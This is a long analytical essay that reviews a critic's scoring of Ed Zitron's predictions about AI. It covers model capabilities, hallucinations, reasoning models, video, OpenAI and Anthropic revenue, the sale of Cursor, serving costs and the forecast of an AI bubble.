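The most serious weakness is that ChatGPT helped draw up the list. By reading the posts, Luu could catch predictions that ChatGPT had misread, but not ones it had left out. A chatbot asked for a writer's predictions will probably favor those that other people have discussed, and people are more likely to discuss Zitron's failures than a modest success like his forecast of OpenAI's next funding round. So the list could make Zitron look worse than he is, even though Luu did not ask for a slanted one. The list is also not a random sample of Zitron's predictions, so a percentage calculated from it would not apply to everything he has written. Luu admits that his guess that most of Zitron's factual statements are wrong isn't based on a random sample either.

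Luu was choosier than some of Zitron's other critics. The list by simianwords includes a remark that visits to ChatGPT in January 2024 were 11% below their peak, which was a statement about the past. It also includes Zitron's claim that AI video would not get "truly fixed just by waiting a year". simianwords told readers to compare videos from then and now. Another user replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a business that justified the spending, and pointed out that Sora, OpenAI's video product, was no longer around. Luu's rules would exclude the traffic figure, but a grader would still have to judge what Zitron meant by "fixed", and Luu was the only grader.

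Luu thinks that scoring the predictions well would take someone with far more endurance than he has, or a team whose members rate them independently. He doubts that anyone would go to the trouble when the faults are so easy to see. He compares the work to programming with a buggy compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. After a day of hitting the compiler's bugs, a programmer starts to blame it for his own mistakes. Reading Zitron had a similar effect on Luu, so he expects mistakes in his own review. He doesn't consider his work thorough in general, and estimates that matching the most careful person he can think of would take him at least 10 to 100 times as long.

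Luu sees the mix-up of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 as the kind of mistake he had expected, and both chatbots that checked the essay missed it. He puts part of the blame on Zitron's writing, which often relies on vague implications between statements. That is fair, but a grader who has just read many bad arguments may, without noticing, choose the reading of an unclear sentence that counts against its author. Judging by the essay, Luu resisted this at least some of the time, since he rejected ChatGPT's harsher misreadings and cleared Zitron of having predicted OpenAI's outright collapse. A better check would be for someone else to pick posts at random from Zitron's archive, extract every resolved prediction, and grade them before looking at Luu's verdicts.

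## Predictions that AI models would stop improving

Zitron made most of his predictions about capability between February and December 2024, and he gave a reason for each one. Luu judges both the predictions and the reasons wrong, and thinks two of the reasons looked wrong even at the time.

### What Zitron predicted in 2024

In February, Zitron wrote in *Subprime Intelligence* that generative AI was reaching "the upper limits" of what it could do and how accurate it could be. He placed it near the top of an S-curve, where a technology that has improved quickly starts to level off, because he thought models would keep hallucinating. He argued that a model asked to draw a monkey doesn't know what a monkey is and draws whatever its training data makes most likely, which may have the wrong number of arms. Such a guess can be good but never reliable, so he called hallucinations hard limits rather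 than problems that engineers would fix. He expected them to do the most damage on complex tasks. Luu probably had this post in mind when he summarized Zitron as arguing that hallucination rates would fall no further, which would cap AI at its 2024 level.

In March, Zitron wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that progress had "unquestionably slowed". As evidence, he cited OpenAI's admission that GPT-4, its best model, might be worse at some tasks. In parts of the post he only asked questions, such as what if AI could never do much more than it did then, but near the end he explicitly predicted that it wouldn't do much more. He also thought AI couldn't develop much further without more efficient chips and a breakthrough in energy. In April, Zitron (2024) wrote in *The AI Bubble Is Bursting* that four "intractable problems" would stop generative AI from going much further, the first being its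 demand for energy.

In May, Zitron turned to Sora, an OpenAI model that makes short video clips from written descriptions. OpenAI had let a few filmmakers try it, and a Toronto group called Shy Kids had used it for *Air Head*, an 80-second film about a man with a balloon for a head. In *OpenAI's Video Generating AI Is Dead On Arrival*, Zitron (2024) listed a dozen moments at which the balloon changed size and told his podcast listeners that this wasn't going to get better. Sora generated each shot separately and couldn't carry a character from one to the next. It took 10 to 20 minutes to produce a few seconds of low-resolution footage, often in slow motion that the filmmakers hadn't asked for. Zitron thought a much better version would need more training data and computing power than existed, and that OpenAI would also have to teach it film terms that mean different things on different sets.

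His guest on the episode, Walter Woodman of Shy Kids, disagreed, saying that Sora was in its toddler phase and had already improved massively since the group began using it. They had put a balloon over the hero's face because Sora couldn't keep a face the same between shots. They had generated about 300 clips to make their film, and Woodman considered that much waste fairly normal for filmmaking. Zitron thought Woodman was accepting OpenAI's marketing, but conceded that he might be right if the tools did improve.

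In July, in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, Zitron argued that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could do little more than it already did and only get better "in a linear fashion". He also expected a shortage of training data. He said the next GPT model would need four to five times as much data as GPT-4, at a time when publishers were blocking AI companies from taking their work, and he wasn't sure enough existed to get past one more generation. Developers might turn to synthetic data, which models or programs produce, but he warned that this could cause "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse over time. He hedged more here than elsewhere, saying that he was not an engineer, that new functions were theoretically possible, and that OpenAI might be working on things he didn't know about.

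By December, Zitron had mostly stopped hedging, and he wrote in *Godot Isn't Making it* that "the models aren't going to get better." Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models, partly because new, high-quality human writing was hard to find, and that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Zitron took this as confirmation. He argued that developers could improve models only with more data or more computing power, and that both were giving diminishing returns, so Orion and its competitors would underwhelm. He also thought that agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions on a computer, might be generative AI's last product.

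### Hallucinations and work that a computer can check

Zitron was right that hallucinations would persist. Models still make false statements in 2026, and when Luu asked ChatGPT to check his essay, it flagged a number of correct things as errors. In a 2025 discussion with Bateman, Zitron said that models were still probabilistic "even at scale", so nobody could rely on them to do the same thing twice. Bateman replied that anyone who had used the tools knew their limitations, and companies were buying them anyway. Zitron wrongly assumed that a model that makes errors can only produce work that contains them.

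Programming shows why this doesn't follow. A model writes code, and a compiler rejects it if it isn't a valid program. If the code compiles, automatic tests run it on cases where the right answer is known. When something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. A hallucination in code is often a call to a function that doesn't exist, which usually makes the program fail at once, so these checks catch it.

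Suppose a model gets a task right on 30% of its attempts and the tests catch every mistake. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat a misunderstanding, and real tests miss some mistakes. But each error message gives the model information it didn't have before. Even if the model hallucinated as often as before, the finished program would be far more reliable than the first draft.

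The loop of testing and fixing helps most on long tasks, where Zitron expected hallucinations to do the most harm. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If it tests its work as it goes, it can fix a mistake before building on it.

Luu wrote in 2024 that AI could write halfway decent code if someone put it in a loop until the code compiled and the tests passed. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have since come to work this way. Luu wasn't a heavy user of AI then, but he says any heavy user could see ways to reduce hallucinations that few people were applying yet. That December, Zitron looked at a demonstration of an early agent, in which Anthropic's model operated a web browser. Anthropic admitted that the agent was slow and made many mistakes. Zitron treated the mistakes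 as more hallucinations, which he called a "totally unfixable problem", and didn't consider that an agent might notice a mistake and correct it.

Zitron's argument holds up better for work that a computer can't fully check, such as legal briefs. One of his examples from February 2024 was a lawyer fined $5,000 after relying on ChatGPT for a brief that cited an invented case. An agent can look up each citation, but somebody still has to judge whether the case supports the argument. Zitron later repeated in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* that models "cannot be trusted to execute tasks efficiently or even correctly". That is a good reason to check a model's work, but it doesn't support a forecast that the work would stop improving.

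### Training data beyond the web

The argument about data starts from scaling laws. According to a passage posted in 2023 by Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, these laws predict some rough measures of a model's ability from the amount of training data, the size of the model and the computing power used to train it. If developers run out of text, they can no longer increase the amount of training data. Zitron was right that this was a problem, and the Bloomberg report suggests that the companies knew it.

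He was also right that model collapse can happen. A model reproduces common patterns more faithfully than rare ones. If a second model learns only from the first one's output, it loses some of the rare patterns, and a third trained on the second's output loses more. But this is a risk when developers train on model output without checking it or mixing in human data. They can filter out the bad output if they have some way to identify it.

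Reinforcement learning gives developers a way to improve a model without more human writing. A developer builds an environment, which is a task with an automatic test of success, such as a broken program and the tests it should pass after repair. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes it more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. Developers can produce such tasks in bulk, for example by breaking working programs or generating mathematics problems whose answers a computer can verify.

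Luu doesn't work on machine learning, but says that within minutes of being told what a reinforcement learning environment was, he thought of several ways to generate useful synthetic data, none of which he assumes were new. He adds that developers could also put more effort into collecting good human data, instead of taking whatever was easiest to scrape, such as Reddit comments. Synthetic data also had a famous precedent in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned to play chess and Go better than any human by playing against itself, without human games to learn from.

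This was enough to show in 2024 that a shortage of web text need not end progress, but not how much progress the other methods would bring. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, while most office work has neither, so a reasonable person could have doubted that the method would carry over. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the critique of Zitron in The Argument, admits that in 2024 she too found it plausible that building bigger models wouldn't be worthwhile.

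Zitron deserves some credit for his forecast about Orion. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a lukewarm reception, much as he had predicted. His forecast was sound because it concerned a method he understood, training a bigger model on more text. He then assumed that AI could not improve beyond the limits of that method.

### Models that reason before answering

In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on another method of improving its models, a project called Strawberry that was meant to give them advanced reasoning. Zitron thought this might need entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics, and called success "very, very unlikely". OpenAI released the result two months later as o1.

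An ordinary language model starts writing its answer immediately and uses roughly the same amount of computing power on each word, whether the question is easy or hard. A reasoning model first writes out its working, sometimes at great length, and can try an approach, detect an error and start again. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its working led to a correct answer. Longer working tends to produce better answers to hard problems, so developers could now improve results by using more computing power when someone used the model, as well as when they trained it. Researchers call this test-time reasoning.

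None of this needed new branches of psychology. o1 was still a transformer, so the July forecast about the limits of that design failed too. OpenAI also didn't have to wait for the breakthroughs in chips and energy that Zitron had thought necessary in March. The Hacker News user simianwords points out that Zitron wrote some of his predictions before reasoning models came out. That partly excuses him, because few people outside OpenAI could have known how well Strawberry was going.

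Zitron had no such excuse in December, when o1 had been available for almost three months. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, he mentioned o1 and a report that OpenAI might combine it with its next main model. He noted Sam Altman's suggestion that the combination could write a lot of very difficult code, but replied that nobody at OpenAI or in the press seemed able to explain what it would be good for. Altman's suggestion turned out to be about right. Zitron also predicted that readers would soon see "desperate stories" about gains that didn't come from training new models. He had already criticized the journalist Casey Newton for writing, correctly, that diminishing returns in training might matter less than people guessed.

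### Video

AI video improved within about a year and a half of Zitron's podcast. In March 2024 he had mocked OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, for saying that users would "eventually" be able to add sound to Sora's clips. By late 2025 Google's Veo 3 was generating video with sound. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* described Sora users making mini episodes about alien invasions, and staff at the toy companies Mattel and Toys "R" Us using the technology to prototype characters. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, an essay from the same period, reported that image and video models had become much better since before the 2024 US election, and that its author no longer assumed a video was real.

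These examples count against the prediction that AI video wouldn't get "truly fixed" within a year. The defense that "fixed" meant a viable business may hold for that line, which simianwords quotes without giving a source, but it doesn't hold for the podcast, where Zitron based his case mostly on technical faults such as inconsistent shots, low resolution and hallucinated slow motion.

Zitron's narrower forecast that Sora was "not going to generate movies" has been more accurate. Sora is gone, and generating a few minutes of footage is still far from generating a feature film from a description. Luu says that people now use quite a lot of AI footage and that it is disrupting cheaper kinds of video work. That would be a large change for the people who do this work, but it falls short of replacing a film studio.

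### How much the models have improved

Some of the clearest evidence against these predictions comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Later models have scored many times higher. The entire rise came after the dates by which Zitron had said models had peaked.

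One commenter who replied to simianwords argued that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, show only linear improvement, so Zitron's July 2024 forecast had been correct. But Zitron also wrote that he saw no signs that transformers could do significantly more than they already did. The rise on FrontierMath is significant whether or not it is linear. Most benchmarks also have a maximum score of 100%, so they can't show exponential growth for long.

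simianwords answered with a measure that has no maximum, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR takes a set of mostly software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The commenter dismissed it as a weird benchmark that had managed to squeeze out an exponential.

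Luu doesn't trust METR's measure either. He says it isn't meaningful and thinks people would do better to rely on their general impression than on a misleading analysis. He also says that widely cited tests of AI are frequently flawed, and here he partly agrees with Zitron, who wrote in December 2024 that benchmarks were increasingly easy to game. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a test, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. So a high score on FrontierMath is good evidence of progress on hard mathematics problems, but weaker evidence of progress on anything else.

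Luu relies more on what people can now do with AI. With a few minutes of his own time, he had AI build a new engine for searching text by pattern, including a compiler that turns each search into machine code. He then had AI make ripgrep, a popular and already fast search program, run faster on the searches Codex makes on his computer. He estimates that hiring people with the expertise to do this would probably have cost more than a million dollars before language models. He also found AI fact-checking nearly useless in 2025 and halfway decent in 2026.

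Such examples can mislead, because people report the projects that worked. Piper gave more ordinary examples in The Argument. She wrote that she asks Claude to reproduce academic papers, to find which books in a set are missing from the school library and where they are cheapest, and to work out which soccer club trains at the local recreation center and how to sign her son up. She also wrote that by almost every measure AI improved faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. Running a model as good as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out. In the summer of 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient".

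### "Trapped in amber" and "basically the same"

Zitron also kept saying that models had not improved recently. Luu points out that his statements together imply almost no progress between December 2023 and August 2026, even if he was speaking loosely each time.

The earliest of these predictions is from December 2024, when Zitron wrote that generative AI had been "trapped in amber for over a year". He was writing about its products. He went on to say that no industry-defining product had appeared, and he cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that more powerful models don't unlock new features. Someone could believe this and still think that the models had improved. But in the same post Zitron wrote that the technology didn't do much more than it had a few months earlier, and that every new version had been merely "iterative". Luu's reading of Zitron's position is therefore fair, although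 the sentence Luu quotes is not the best evidence for it.

In January 2026, Zitron said that the models themselves were basically the same as a year earlier and had "the same efficacy". In January 2025, Anthropic had not yet released Claude Code. On January 27, 2026, Willison described a basic web browser renderer, the part that turns a page's code into what the reader sees. One engineer and one agent had built it in three days, in 20,000 lines of code. Willison had thought that such a project would take a large team of agents and millions of lines.

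A friend of Luu's gave up on an interview with Zitron because of an exchange about whether agents had become more capable, which Zitron denied. When the interviewer said that people who used the models for their jobs had seen them get much better in the past year, Zitron replied, "have they?" The interviewer said yes. Luu notes that Zitron could technically say he was only asking a question, but thinks his meaning is obvious from everything else he has said. Later in the interview, Zitron argued that nobody would make a movie with AI, which has no bearing on whether the models had improved at other things. When Luu asked ChatGPT to find the interview, it found several in which Zitron had responded in much the same way.

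By the middle of 2026 Zitron had conceded that models might be better at coding, and in August he conceded that they could do more than they used to. Luu acknowledges these concessions but adds that Zitron frequently contradicts himself. Coding is also a large exception, since Piper estimates that American companies spend around $250 billion a year on the salaries of software engineers and testers. Despite these concessions, Zitron still expected the models to do the same things in another year.

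### "He never said that"

Luu read every major discussion of Zitron that he could find on Hacker News and Lobsters, two forums for programmers. When someone mentioned that Zitron had said in 2024 and 2025 that, for fundamental reasons, language models couldn't improve further, Zitron's defenders often replied that he had never said so.

Zitron's more careful posts give some support for reading his predictions as cautious. In July 2024 he wrote that he was not saying generative AI would definitely fail, and much of his March post is in the form of questions. But Zitron doesn't remember those posts as cautious. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, he reviewed his year month by month, and wrote that he had warned in March that generative AI had already peaked, in April that GPT-5 might not be a significant advance, and in July that the transformer was a dead end. Near the end of the post he wrote, "I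 was right then and I'm right now."

Other defenders of Zitron accept that he said models would stop improving and maintain that he was right. Luu had assumed that people who wrote this were giving a stock reply without reading what they were replying to. After he published the essay, a fair number of readers wrote to say that the models of 2026 really are no better than those of 2023 or 2024. He doubts that anything would persuade someone who has looked at the evidence and still thinks so. For people who haven't followed the changes, he links to a comparison of AI video from 2023 and 2025 and to a clip from August 2026, because anyone can see the difference without knowing how to program.

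A friend of Luu's noticed a third reply, that Zitron is early rather than wrong. People can reasonably say this about a crash, which may still come, but it makes little sense for a claim that AI had reached its limit in 2024. Even if progress stopped tomorrow, the models would already be well past the level where Zitron said they would stay.

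## Predictions about revenue, users, sale prices and a crash

Zitron's business predictions are easier to check than his predictions about capability because several include a sum of money, a number of users or a date. Google's chatbot Gemini passed a target he had called unrealistic. The programming tool Cursor sold for six times the price he had thought implausible, OpenAI met the first part of a revenue forecast he had likened to a crime, and the AI bubble did not pop by the middle of 2026. His larger claim is that OpenAI cannot pay for what it has ordered and will drag other companies down when it fails. This is unresolved, and some evidence supports it.

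### Gemini's 500 million users

In December 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other leaders told staff that they wanted Gemini to reach 500 million monthly users, according to Android Authority. *Google Wants 500 Million Gemini AI Users by Year's End*, published by PYMNTS, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Pichai wanted this by the end of 2025. Zitron called the figure "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named Pichai as the person to fire.

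In his February 2025 post *The Generative AI Con*, Zitron cited as evidence an estimate by the data company Similarweb that Gemini's website had 47.3 million visitors that January. If those were all its users, Gemini would have had to grow more than tenfold in 11 months. But the estimate left out everyone who used Gemini through a phone app. Zitron made the same mistake about ChatGPT in that post, and he admitted it a week later in Where's Your Ed At, under the heading "Mea Culpa".

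Gemini passed the target early. Willison quotes the figure of more than 650 million monthly users that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in its results for the third quarter of 2025. Luu gives 750 million for the end of the year. Alphabet was using that figure by February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so it probably describes the last months of 2025. The app reached a billion in August 2026.

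Zitron replied that Google had manufactured the growth. In April 2025, when Gemini had 350 million users, he pointed out in *Reality Check* that Google had begun replacing its older Assistant with Gemini in early March. He has a point about the user count. SiliconANGLE notes that Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome and Search, which brings in many users by default, and that Google has never explained how it defines a monthly active user. Google also has not disclosed how many of these users pay.

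None of this makes the prediction correct, because Zitron said that Google could not reach 500 million users. He himself wrote in April that Google would have billions of Gemini users if it replaced its search engine with Gemini, so by his own account it could reach 500 million. Dennis Snell, who commented on Luu's essay, made a similar objection. He noted that Zitron had also accused Google of forcing AI into everything, which is how a company would reach such a target.

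### The price of Cursor

Zitron thought that Cursor was dying, and his explanation was reasonable. Cursor charged programmers a subscription and bought much of its computing from Anthropic, which also sold a programming tool. Subscriptions then stopped making financial sense when customers began using agents. DSHR's Blog (2025) quoted a description of customers on Anthropic's unlimited plan who ran the model around the clock, using perhaps a thousand times as much as someone chatting with it, and Anthropic withdrew the plan. The same blog cited Zitron's post *AI Is A Money Trap* on the effect on Cursor, which had to pay more for the models while Anthropic competed for its customers.

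From this Zitron inferred that Cursor would sell at a fire-sale price and that $10 billion was not plausible. In one place, though, Luu says Zitron implied the $10 billion limit by saying that Cursor had no realistic buyer. The prediction was wrong either way, because SpaceX acquired Cursor in 2026, as Tsai noted in June, and both Tsai and Luu give the price as $60 billion.

A high price doesn't show that Cursor made money. Someone who believes in a bubble should expect buyers to overpay until it bursts, so Zitron had reason to predict a high price. He also seems to have overlooked what Cursor might be worth to a particular buyer. SpaceX already owned the AI company xAI, so it could run Cursor on its own models and worry less about Anthropic's prices.

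The sale also counted against a broader claim. In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron wrote in August 2025 that AI startups were raising money at valuations that made it "impossible for them to ever sell or go public". He thought it would be nearly impossible for OpenAI or Anthropic to go public. Cursor has since sold, and xAI reached the stock market as part of SpaceX. By early November 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document a company submits to American regulators before a listing. Zitron added that any listing would expose rotten finances. Investors can now check Anthropic's finances, because an S-1 must include audited accounts.

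### The revenue forecasts

In the autumn of 2024, the New York Times described OpenAI's fundraising documents, which forecast revenue of $3.7 billion that year, $11.6 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. Zitron called this "so egregious that I am surprised it's not some kind of financial crime". He pointed out that OpenAI would have to more than triple its revenue in a year, found no precedent for it, and thought growth was already faltering. He calculated that ChatGPT needed about 18 million paying users beyond the roughly 11 million it had, even if the price rose by $2 a month. It had 15.5 million paying users by the end of January 2025.

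In April 2025 The Information published newer, higher OpenAI forecasts. Zitron listed them year by year in *Reality Check*, asked how any of them could come true, and doubted that OpenAI would reach even the 2025 figure.

| Year | Forecast, autumn 2024 | Forecast, April 2025 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | – | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13 billion | $13.07 billion |
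| 2026 | – | $29 billion | $2 billion a month by March |
| 2027 | – | $54 billion | – |
| 2028 | – | $86 billion | – |
| 2029 | $100 billion | $125 billion | – |

The revenue figures for 2024 and 2025 are from OpenAI's audited accounts, which someone leaked to Zitron. He shared them with the Financial Times, which confirmed that they were genuine, according to Obsolete's June 2026 article *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. OpenAI beat the first forecast for 2025 by about 13% and slightly exceeded the second.

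Zitron objects to how OpenAI counts revenue. In Where's Your Ed At, he noted that the company includes the 20% of sales it gives to Microsoft, and that it kept only a little over $10 billion for 2025. That is useful to know about the business, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The same fundraising documents put 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion, which matches the audited accounts, so the forecast and the result almost certainly use the same definition of revenue.

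Luu is therefore right that OpenAI has achieved the forecast so far, but the targets for 2026 and later are still untested. Revenue would have to grow by about 66% a year to get from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2029. Reaching the forecast $29 billion in 2026 would take an average of $2.4 billion a month, slightly above the rate in March. That forecast can be checked when the year's accounts are ready.

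Zitron was further off about Anthropic. In February 2025 he discussed its revenue forecasts, which The Information had also published: $2.2 billion for 2025, and for 2027 a most likely figure of $12 billion and an optimistic one of $34.5 billion. He called the targets obscene and fantastical, and found it laughable that $20 billion could come from selling other developers access to the models. Anthropic beat its 2025 forecast even by Zitron's own count of $3.6 billion, which left out some weeks. By April 2026 he was citing monthly revenue of $2.3 to $2.5 billion, up from $700 million in December. At that rate, a year's revenue would be $28 to $30 billion, more than twice the most likely figure for 2027.

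Zitron's explanation was that the companies might be lying. In 2026, as Piper recounts in The Argument, he compared OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He said that he had no proof but would bet that OpenAI was counting free usage as revenue. He had raised similar doubts the previous November in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble Vol. 2*. Working backward from Microsoft's share, he calculated that OpenAI's 2024 revenue was at least $2.5 billion, though he said that this left out some income. The press had reported $3.7 billion, and the leaked accounts showed that the press reports were right. The accounts don't cover 2026, but they make it harder to believe that OpenAI invents its revenue.

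### "No later than Q2 2026"

When someone asked Zitron to guess when the bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". He said this in or before November 2025, when Luu's record ends. That quarter ended on June 30, 2026.

The bubble had not popped by the conditions Zitron set in *AI Bubble 2027*, though what counts as popping is debatable. He expected AI companies to die because they could not raise more money, list their shares or find a buyer. By the deadline, OpenAI had raised $122 billion, SpaceX, which included xAI, had listed its shares, and Cursor had found a buyer. Alphabet did not rein in its spending either, and by August it had raised its forecast of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, to between $195 and $205 billion.

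People who agree with Zitron that there is a bubble didn't think it had burst. In July, DSHR's Blog (2026) described it as feeding on itself. The blog quoted an analysis of the first quarter of 2026, when Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains outside their normal business, mostly from increases in the value of assets they can't easily sell. These gains raised the combined earnings of S&P 500 companies by about 12%. Without them, earnings would have grown at about their five-year average of 16%. If AI companies make up much of those holdings, as seems likely, then rising AI valuations were raising the profits that investors used to justify rising share prices. This is good evidence both that there was a bubble and that it was still inflating after Zitron's deadline.

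Zitron had missed before. Piper links to six posts in which he said the bubble was about to burst, and contrasts a March 2024 post asking whether AI had peaked with one from April 21, 2026, in which he said things were "beginning to unwind". In April 2025 he took reports that Amazon and Microsoft were pausing some data center leases as a sign that spending was coming down. In January 2026 he predicted on his podcast that 2026 would be the year of reckoning for the bubble, according to the summary of Better Offline's *The Year Ahead* (2026), and that prediction remains open until the end of December.

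### What a model costs to serve and to develop

Zitron had long said that OpenAI loses money on each use of its models, and in late 2025 he told Bateman that running the models alone cost OpenAI two or three times what it earned. According to Obsolete, the leaked accounts show that serving customers cost $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. After those costs, OpenAI kept 28% of its revenue in 2024 and 43% in 2025, a share known as its gross margin.

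Growth adds to the losses of a company that loses money on every sale, but a company that makes money on every sale can, if it grows enough, cover its fixed costs, which for an AI company are mainly the research and computing that go into new models. In February 2025 Zitron projected that OpenAI would lose $14.4 billion that year, assuming it would keep spending $2.25 for every dollar it took in. At least one part of that spending, the cost of serving customers, fell from about 72 cents of each dollar of revenue to 57.

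The accounts don't fully disprove Zitron's figures. His documents showed that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on running models in the 21 months to September 2025, but the cost of serving customers in the accounts is only $10.2 billion for the full 24 months. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI records some of this computing, perhaps for free users or for research, under another heading. In that case, the 43% margin would make the business look more profitable than it is. But his ratio can't be right either. OpenAI took in $16.8 billion over the two years. Even if it was already earning $2 billion a month in the last quarter of 2025, a rate it did not announce until March, about $10.8 billion of that came in the first 21 months. Using Zitron's own cost figure, OpenAI spent at most about 15% more on running its models than it earned. That would still be bad for a software company, but it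 is far less than two or three times as much.

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, analyzed the finances of one model, GPT-5, from its development to its replacement, as Piper describes in The Argument. Epoch estimated what OpenAI spent to develop GPT-5 and what it earned each month from serving it through subscriptions, business contracts and sales to developers. It concluded that OpenAI made money serving the model, but not enough to recover the development cost before the next generation replaced it.

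If a model brings in R dollars a month, costs C a month to serve, stays in use for T months and cost D to develop, its lifetime profit is T × (R − C) − D. For GPT-5, R − C was positive but the lifetime profit was negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cost $6 billion to develop, brings in $1 billion a month and costs $600 million a month to serve. After 12 months it has earned back $4.8 billion and is still $1.2 billion short. It would break even at 15 months, but by then a competitor may have released something better and taken the customers.

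Growth alone doesn't fix this shortfall. If the next model earns twice as much and costs twice as much to develop, the shortfall doubles too. A company in this position needs revenue that grows faster than its development costs, models that last longer, or investors who will keep covering the gap. OpenAI presumably used some of what it learned from developing GPT-5 in later models, so charging the full development cost to GPT-5 may be too harsh.

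Piper thinks Zitron should argue that OpenAI and Anthropic release models slightly too fast to recoup their costs, mostly to keep up with each other, and that the race could bankrupt the loser or even both. But that argument starts from the premise that serving a model is profitable, which Zitron had rejected. He cited people who used between $1,000 and $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200 monthly subscription. Piper replies that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest customers.

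### Whether OpenAI can pay for what it has ordered

By November 2025 OpenAI had taken on about $1.4 trillion in obligations, mostly for computing, and its revenue was $13 billion a year. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked Sam Altman how the company would pay, Altman got angry. Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) recounted the exchange and noted that the American subprime mortgage market, whose failure set off the 2008 crisis, was about $1.3 trillion. It added that a foreclosed house could nearly always be sold for something.

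The comparison is loose because subprime lenders had already paid out the money, while OpenAI's obligations are largely promises to buy computing over many years, much of it from data centers that haven't been built yet. If OpenAI failed, its suppliers would miss out on expected revenue, but they would lose money only on what they had already built or borrowed for.

The bank HSBC gave Zitron's side more careful support that month. It projected that OpenAI would still be unprofitable in 2030, even with 44% of the world's adults as users, and would need at least another $207 billion of computing to keep up with its plans, Fortune (2025) reported. HSBC was still optimistic about AI, which it called a "megacycle", and expected OpenAI to lead the industry in revenue. OpenAI has since raised more than half that $207 billion in a single round, which shows both how much money it needs and how willing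 investors have been to supply it.

In *AI Bubble 2027*, Zitron described how a failure would spread through OpenAI's suppliers. CoreWeave had borrowed billions of dollars to build data centers, and OpenAI had agreed to pay it $11.9 billion over five years. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave would struggle to repay its lenders and would stop buying Nvidia's chips. Oracle was expecting as much as $30 billion a year from OpenAI by 2028. Based on Zitron's figures, Nvidia made up about 7% of the value of the American stock market.

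He added to this in 2026 in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, where he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic provide 20% or more of the cloud revenue of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and cited a Microsoft executive's testimony that its partnership with OpenAI had cost more than $100 billion. He also thinks OpenAI's example persuaded the big companies to spend so much. In an essay that the Miami Herald quoted, he wrote that the company's existence "justified an era of mania and opulence". If he is right about that, OpenAI's failure could end the boom even for companies it owes no money.

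One reason to doubt the chain is that if people still wanted to use AI after an OpenAI bankruptcy, somebody else could rent the computing. Piper notes that even if a free model as good as ChatGPT ruined both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that supply computing would probably do well by running it. She also found a tension between two of Zitron's complaints, that companies are building far too many data centers and that many of the data centers are late or canceled. Both may be true, but every canceled data center reduces the glut he is predicting.

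A commenter on Hacker News, whom Tsai quoted in November, put the pessimistic case better than Zitron usually does. He expected heavy users, especially programmers, to move much of their work to cheaper models that anyone can download, so that OpenAI and Anthropic would never earn enough to meet their commitments. If data center capacity then exceeded demand, the losses would reach insurers and private lenders. He was not sure that either company would die, and guessed that larger ones would absorb them. He accepted that the models are useful and that people pay for them; his argument depends only on competition driving the price down.

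### Early or wrong

Zitron could still turn out to have been early rather than wrong about a crash. That defense doesn't work for his predictions that had a date or a price, since those have resolved. A crash also wouldn't fully vindicate his reasoning. In 2024 he expected OpenAI to run out of money because its revenue would not grow much. If OpenAI fails in 2028 because it ordered $1.4 trillion of computing while its revenue was growing quickly, he will have been right that its costs were unsustainable but wrong about why. Most of what happened between 2024 and then would also have surprised anyone who relied on him.

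The defense that Zitron is merely early needs an end date, because otherwise no amount of waiting could count against it. The closest he has given is the February 2027 estimate in *AI Bubble 2027*, where he added that the collapse might take "upwards of a year", so early 2028 is a generous deadline. If the big companies are still increasing their spending by then and the AI labs can still raise money, it will no longer be reasonable to call him early.

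Spending by the big technology companies would be a better test of Zitron's prediction of a crash than the failure of OpenAI, which could lose to Anthropic or Google in an industry that was otherwise thriving. Zitron named a retreat by one of the big companies as a condition for the bubble to burst, and they publish their spending every quarter. One prediction that could be scored is that *Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will together report lower capital spending for calendar year 2027 than for 2026.* The result would be known in early 2028, and Zitron would have to say now how likely he thinks it is.

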